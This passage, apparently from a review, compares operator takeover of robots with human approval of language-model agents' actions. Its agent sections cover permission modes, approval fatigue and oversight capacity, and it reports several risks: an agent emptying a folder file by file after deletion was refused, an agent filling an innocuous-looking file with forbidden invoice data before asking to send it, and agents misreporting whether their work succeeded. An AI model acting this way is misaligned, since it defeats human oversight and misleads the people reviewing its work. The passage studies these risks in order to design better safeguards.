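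The trade-off looked sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. But only two of the six measured performance after failure, so the −0.90 correlation is weak evidence for a general boundary.

Other laboratory results don't fit the pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a control task at various levels of automation. The levels differed in how they split monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out between the person and the computer. Situation awareness tended to rise with automation (correlation +0.60), while performance after the automation failed showed almost no trend.

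Two of the experiments in the meta-analysis involved remote robots. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated space robot arm. More automation consistently improved routine performance and lowered workload and situation awareness. An experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) also measured manual performance after the automation failed. Its correlations with the level of automation were weaker but in the same direction, at +0.32 for routine performance, −0.41 for performance after failure and −0.63 for situation awareness. These are the most relevant laboratory results for robot operators, though two simulations don't cover the range of takeovers in this field.

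### Contrary evidence from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that more automation reduced it. The only one that measured performance after failure, with air traffic controllers, found that more automation had no effect on it.

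In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested predictions from laboratory research with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Crews carried out procedures manually or with one of three degrees of software support. Situation awareness rose with automation, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as the laboratory research had predicted.

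Wickens and colleagues gave several reasons why this might not contradict their findings:

- **What failed.** The fault was a valve that failed to close, while the software that guided the crew kept working. A better test would have made the software fail or give wrong instructions.
- **How the researchers measured awareness.** Crews rated how important various plant readings were. Someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.
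- **What the crews reported.** Their own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.
- **The size of the experiment.** There were eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference in performance.
- **No measure of routine performance.** The experiment could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures because it measured only one side.

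The first objection is the most important for robots. If an arm's joint jams and the sequencing software correctly reports it, the software can help the operator respond, much like the procedure system in the nuclear experiment. But if the software wrongly records that the gripper is empty, the operator has to discover the software's error. The laboratory results are more relevant to the second case.

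Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continued the argument, using three aviation safety events to show that failure had been defined too narrowly. An operator has to deal with the consequences whether the software has crashed, received bad data or worked as designed in the wrong situation.

Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for a nuclear plant, and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness. The disagreement therefore isn't simply between laboratories and nuclear plants. Automation's effect on awareness may depend on how the software presents a procedure and how researchers measure awareness, as well as on the operators' expertise.

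Complex systems also may not have a single "degree" of automation to measure. Jamieson and Skraaning cited a US aviation report in which several airlines had defined fixed levels of automation for pilots. The airlines later dropped these levels because pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations that couldn't be ranked from least to most automated.

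### Search-and-rescue and disaster robots

Even an operator who drives a remote robot continuously can lose track of it. Sellner and colleagues cited Yanco and Drury's research on search-and-rescue robots as an example of work on maintaining awareness during constant contact. The assembly team's operator also had to regain awareness each time a robot called, because they might have been helping another team.

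Conditions at a disaster site can make both problems worse. Chiou and colleagues described how operators used robots to search the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001 with little sleep and with their view obscured by dust or poor light. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers with only brief training drove robots for hours in protective suits while radiation alarms sounded. The robots had some autonomous functions, but people did not trust them and drove entirely by hand, which avoided handovers from automation but left all the driving to tired people.

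### The replay experiment

Sellner and colleagues wanted an operator who had been working on something else to understand a robot's problem quickly. They kept a continuous recording of the last few seconds and played it back when the robot asked for help. They ran an experiment with 32 people to find out how long the recording should be and what it should show.

The participants read about the assembly task and saw one example of each of seven faults that could occur while a robot was docking a beam. They then watched recordings of attempted dockings and chose the fault from a list. Between trials they played a video game to simulate the distraction of other work.

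There were four displays:

- video from the Roving Eye, the robot that carried the team's cameras;
- the same video with a computer drawing of the beam and node, seen from above and from the front of the beam;
- the Roving Eye video with two more videos, one looking down from the Crane and one from outside the work area;
- all three videos and the drawing.

Each recording was a still picture or a clip of 5, 10 or 20 seconds, which made 16 combinations. Each person tried four of them six times, for a total of 768 trials across all participants. The researchers balanced the order to reduce the effect of practice.

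| | Fastest diagnosis | Most accurate diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of recording | 5 to 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Display | Roving Eye video, alone or with the drawing | Roving Eye video with the other two videos |

Adding the drawing didn't significantly slow people down, but adding the other videos did. Sellner and colleagues suspected that combining several raw videos took more effort than reading a simplified drawing, though they had no direct proof. People were significantly more accurate with the extra videos than with the Roving Eye video alone. Adding the drawing to all three videos didn't significantly improve accuracy further.

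The results for recording length are partly due to how the researchers measured time. They started the clock when playback began, and nobody could answer until it finished, so a 20-second clip took at least 20 seconds even if the fault was obvious after five. The still picture had no such minimum, yet people answered significantly faster with a 5- or 10-second clip, so seeing the beam move evidently saved more time than it took to watch.

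Whether a more accurate display is worth the extra time depends on the cost of a wrong diagnosis. If a display takes *x* seconds longer and raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by *a*, it saves time overall when:

a × W > x

W is the time that a wrong diagnosis wastes. Suppose a longer clip takes 10 more seconds to watch and raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. Watching it saves time on average if W is more than 100 seconds. These figures are invented, but a mistaken recovery that makes a robot reposition and dock again could easily take that long.

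The experiment measured only diagnosis, not the whole takeover, because nobody had to fix the fault. Sellner and colleagues recognised that wrong diagnoses might therefore slow the team more than their results suggested. They also wanted to repeat the test with experts, who might learn all they needed from a shorter recording. Still, the experiment gave them a way to estimate how long an operator needs to get oriented, which their software could use to decide whether to call for help.

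A few seconds of video helped the participants here, while Bainbridge's plant operators wanted at least 15 minutes. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. The participants had to recognise one of seven known faults in a single docking, whereas a plant operator has to understand many connected processes and may face a fault that isn't on any list.

### Taking over a movement, a step or a plan

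No experiment described here compared takeovers at all three layers of a robot's software, but *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful starting point. It proposes classifying automation errors using the established distinction between skill (practised action with little conscious thought), rules (links between familiar situations and known responses) and knowledge (used to reason about situations that no rule covers).

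These categories roughly match a movement, a step and a plan. The match is an inference, and so are the likely difficulties in this table:

| What the person takes over | What they need to know | Likely difficulty | Evidence from robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A movement | Where the arm is, what it is touching and which forces the software was controlling | Acting smoothly at once | Measured: after 14 hours of training, novices still took three times as long as experts to assemble a structure |
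| A step | Which step failed, how it failed and what the robot has already tried | Recognising the fault | Measured: people diagnosed docking faults, but did not repair them |
| A plan | Why the tasks are in this order and what depends on each one | Understanding earlier decisions | Observed: Mars rover planners resisted taking responsibility for plans whose development they hadn't followed |

Operators probably have the least time to recover awareness when they take over a movement. An arm moving at 5 centimetres per second travels half a metre during a 10-second replay. The arm should therefore stop somewhere safe before the operator watches the replay, and the software should keep controlling any contact forces until the operator is ready. A short replay can show where the arm went, but it won't restore the operator's sense of how hard to push.

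A short replay is most useful after a failed step because the operator can look for one fault in a limited sequence of events. It would be less useful if the mistake happened before the replay starts. If the robot picked up the wrong beam ten minutes ago, the last 10 seconds might show only a beam that doesn't fit. A log of completed steps would then be more useful, if its entries are correct.

An operator who takes over a plan needs a longer history, including the options the planner rejected and why. Understanding this history may take many minutes, which is acceptable for a parked rover but not for a driverless taxi blocking traffic.

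Recent trials with remote robots cover only part of this range. In a 2025 trial by Ruan and colleagues, warning scores helped people switch control faster, but the operators were taking over driving and had a live view. The trial didn't test someone returning to a half-finished repair or an unfamiliar plan.

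## Human approval of language-model agents' actions

A person supervising a software agent can also step in at the level of a single action, a step or a plan. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as editing a file, filling in a web form or running a command. The model issues each action as a tool call, a request that other software carries out, and that software can pause for a person's approval first.

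### Permission for one tool call

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval before every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default, but one that prevented people from starting a large task and leaving it to run.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but still needs a person's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The person sees the requested action and approves or refuses it. They can also write rules in advance. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and an ask rule prevents any mode from approving an action automatically.

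A refusal blocks only one call. An agent refused permission to delete a folder might still try to empty it file by file. Therefore, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) recommended that tools let people distinguish between rejecting an action and ruling out an approach.

Many users no longer approve most agent actions themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several paid plans. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

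### A pause at a workflow step

Developers who build their own agents can choose where the program pauses. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has an interrupt function that lets a person approve an action, edit its details or reject it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Someone reviewing an email to 400 customers could correct the list of recipients and let the work continue. The consent setting in NASA's station procedures had no option to edit an action.

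Anthropic's toolkit uses a callback, a function in the developer's program that returns a decision. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the callback is the last check and runs only if the deny rules, the permission mode and the allow rules haven't already allowed or blocked the action. A developer who wants a pause before every payment must therefore make sure that no earlier check approves payments, or the callback won't run. The developer also has to decide what the person sees and what happens after a rejection.

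### Review of a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore a project but can't edit it until the user approves a plan.

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype for browsing the web and running code (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Its plan editor lists the steps in ordinary language, and the user can change a step, ask for a new plan or accept the current one. If the user sends comments instead, the lead agent revises the plan and presents it again.

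After accepting an agent's plan, a person may still have to approve individual actions in it. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Approval is always required for actions in the first group, such as uploading a file, and never for those in the last, such as scrolling. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, another language model decides whether to ask the person. The person can also pause the agent, use its browser directly, and then tell it what they changed.

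On 162 test questions, Magentic-UI's success rate rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent when it could consult a simulated user. This user was a language model given side information that included a human-written plan for each question. Magentic-UI asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, so the improvement doesn't measure the value of plan review alone.

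In a study with 12 people, participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. Three found that the agent didn't incorporate their changes, and two had trouble working out what had happened when they returned to a task. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

### From approving actions to watching the work

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the user's role:

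| Role | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| Approver | Resolves problems and signs off on consequential actions |
| Observer | Watches; can only switch the agent off |

They treated the level of autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, since even a very capable agent may be required to consult its user before each action. A person may also change roles during a task, for example by editing a plan as a collaborator and later approving a payment.

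Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence of such changes from Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

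Anthropic interpreted this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The data don't show whether these users interrupted at the right moments or missed other mistakes.

The agent also started transfers of control. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent). In robotics terms, this is mixed initiative, because each side contributes information the other lacks.

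### How many bad actions people catch

Three experiments in 2026 asked people to approve actions one at a time, with very different results:

| Experiment | People in this condition | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 14% |

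The experiments used different people, tasks and requests, so the table can't show which difference caused the figures to vary. But the lowest figure comes from the experiment in which bad requests were rare, as they usually are in real work.

In one experiment, professional testers worked on coding tasks without being told which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937. The share the testers caught fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

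The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. In addition, Anthropic sells the product that did better. The result is strong evidence that an approval prompt can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how an engineer would treat a command on their own live database.

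In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 39 per cent of plans but 3 per cent of permission requests. They may attend more closely to plans, but plans also contain more to disagree with. Neither figure shows how many rejections were correct.

The content of the approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor summary totals but not individual invoices. The agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, but the agent filled the file with invoice rows several steps earlier.

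One study compared four approval prompts, with 20 people and 240 decisions for each. People approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action. This fell to 32.5 per cent when they also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events. A display that connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect reduced it to 24.2 per cent.

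Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more information. The added benefit of organising it was uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With the best display, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

### Grouping approvals with standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could decide in advance what an AI agent may do. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group approved actions one at a time. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

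The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who used them blocked only 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, compared with 60 per cent for people who were asked to approve each action. The rules let few of these actions through automatically. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead.

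The comparison is flawed because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Those who chose "never" also saw fewer prompts, so people who were more permissive answered a larger share of the rest. Still, the result shows that a standing rule doesn't help much if it postpones the decision.

These rules also group actions differently from the robot systems. Permission to spend money covers both the airport ride the user requested and a $25 lounge pass they didn't. On the TaskBoard, an operator approved the known steps of a single job, such as a battery exchange. Tying a software agent's approvals to a task in the same way would make them easier to group safely.

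### More work than reviewers can read

Consecutive events in Magentic-UI are typically about five seconds apart, so an agent takes about 8 minutes to perform 100 actions. Reviewing those actions would take a person 55 minutes at 33 seconds each, as with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. These figures come from different systems, but they show why reading time can limit software agents much as signal delay limits remote robots.

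Moving the review to the end doesn't remove the limit on how much people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that wanted to double its output with AI, using 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

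The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Yet the company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a count of reversals can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

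Some projects may keep up with human review better than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations and found that humans continued to review about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

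Software can save a supervisor's attention by requesting approval only for risky actions, but people don't fully agree on which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A filter that suits one supervisor will therefore request approval too often or too rarely for another.

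### Pausing a database migration

Suppose a shop stores customers' full names in one column of its database, and an agent has to split the names into first and last. The agent lists the programs that read the old column, copies the database, writes a script and tests it on the copy. Next it will run the script on the live database, update the programs and delete the old column.

The early steps can't harm the live data if the agent can access only the copy, so the person can approve them as a group. The person adds breakpoints before the live run and before the deletion, and specifies that the task succeeds only if the number of customers stays the same and joining each first and last name reproduces the original name.

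The trial passes both tests, but the person reads the script and notices that it splits names at the first space, which gives Mary Ann Smith the last name "Ann Smith". They pause the agent, edit the script to split at the last space, and add a third test with 20 names they have split by hand. Then they tell the agent to resume.

The agent now faces the same handback problem as a robot whose tools have moved. The text it works from still contains the old script and a successful trial. It might overwrite the person's correction, or run the new script on live data without testing it. It doesn't need to start again, though, because the edit affects only some of its earlier work:

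| Work before the pause | Still valid? | What to do on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| List of programs | Yes | Keep it |
| Copy of the database | No, the trial changed it | Make a fresh copy |
| Script | No, the person edited it | Read the current file |
| Trial | No, it used the old script | Run all three tests again |

The new trial fails on Ludwig van Beethoven because the script puts "van" with his first name. The person's correction was also wrong, and the test reveals this because, like 3T's success tests, it applies no matter who did the work.

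Once the script passes its tests, the agent requests approval to run it on the live database. The approval prompt should show the current script and the test results, because the command "run split-names" is the same for every version. If anyone edits the script after approval, the software should require approval again. Hossain and colleagues similarly wanted approval to apply only to the exact action the person had reviewed.

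The agent should ask separately before deleting the old column, because afterwards the shop may have to restore a backup instead of returning to that column. If 30 customers register each hour and somebody discovers a fault four hours after the deletion, a backup made just before it will be missing 120 customers.

### Where software agents differ from robots

A tool call can have almost any effect, whereas a robot skill such as "close gripper" has a named effect, even if the gripper sometimes grabs the wrong object. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the file. Of 290 reports of file problems involving agents, 31 involved uninformative approvals like this, and 80 involved users who had approved everything automatically. These reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often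 approvals fail overall.

Success is also harder to define. Unlike a task in 3T, a step in Magentic-UI's plan has no required success test, only a title, some details and an assigned agent. The lead agent, itself a language model, judges whether the step is complete. The same model may therefore plan an action, interpret its result and report that the action worked.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and 62.6 per cent of the survey respondents doubted whether agents did what they claimed. Separate monitoring can help, as it did with robots. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the actual tool calls and traces which files went into each new file, without relying on the agent's account, and it detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. For the database, the equivalent is to run the three tests outside the model and show the person their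 output.

In other ways, a software agent is easier to supervise than a robot. A program can compare two versions of a file almost instantly and list every changed line, while a robot may need a slow camera scan to find a moved wrench. An agent can also usually wait between actions safely, whereas a robot that stops may drop what it is holding. Restoring an old version can undo many mistakes, and in Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million tool calls, Claude classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. Those classifications could be wrong, though, and even a rare irreversible action can do great damage. Comparing files also won't reveal an email the agent has sent or a change it has made to someone else's system.

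The lessons from robot control about separate monitoring and rechecking apply well when an agent's work has clear tests and recorded changes. Grouping steps under one approval is riskier, because a single command can do much more than its name suggests. A sandbox makes grouping safer by limiting in advance which files and services a command can reach.

### Documented influence and resemblance

Some ideas about software agents come from earlier work on robots and automation. Feng and colleagues based their definition of autonomy on one from robotics, the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded levels of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots, then adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents. Hossain and colleagues used Endsley's account of situation awareness to justify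 stating an action's consequences.

Other similarities may be independent solutions to the same problem. Magentic-UI treats the user as another member of its team of agents, much as 3T let its sequencing layer assign steps to a person. But Mozannar and colleagues describe their design as an adaptation of Magentic-One, an earlier team of software agents. LangChain's pauses also resemble 3T's breakpoints, but that alone doesn't show that LangChain's developers borrowed the idea.
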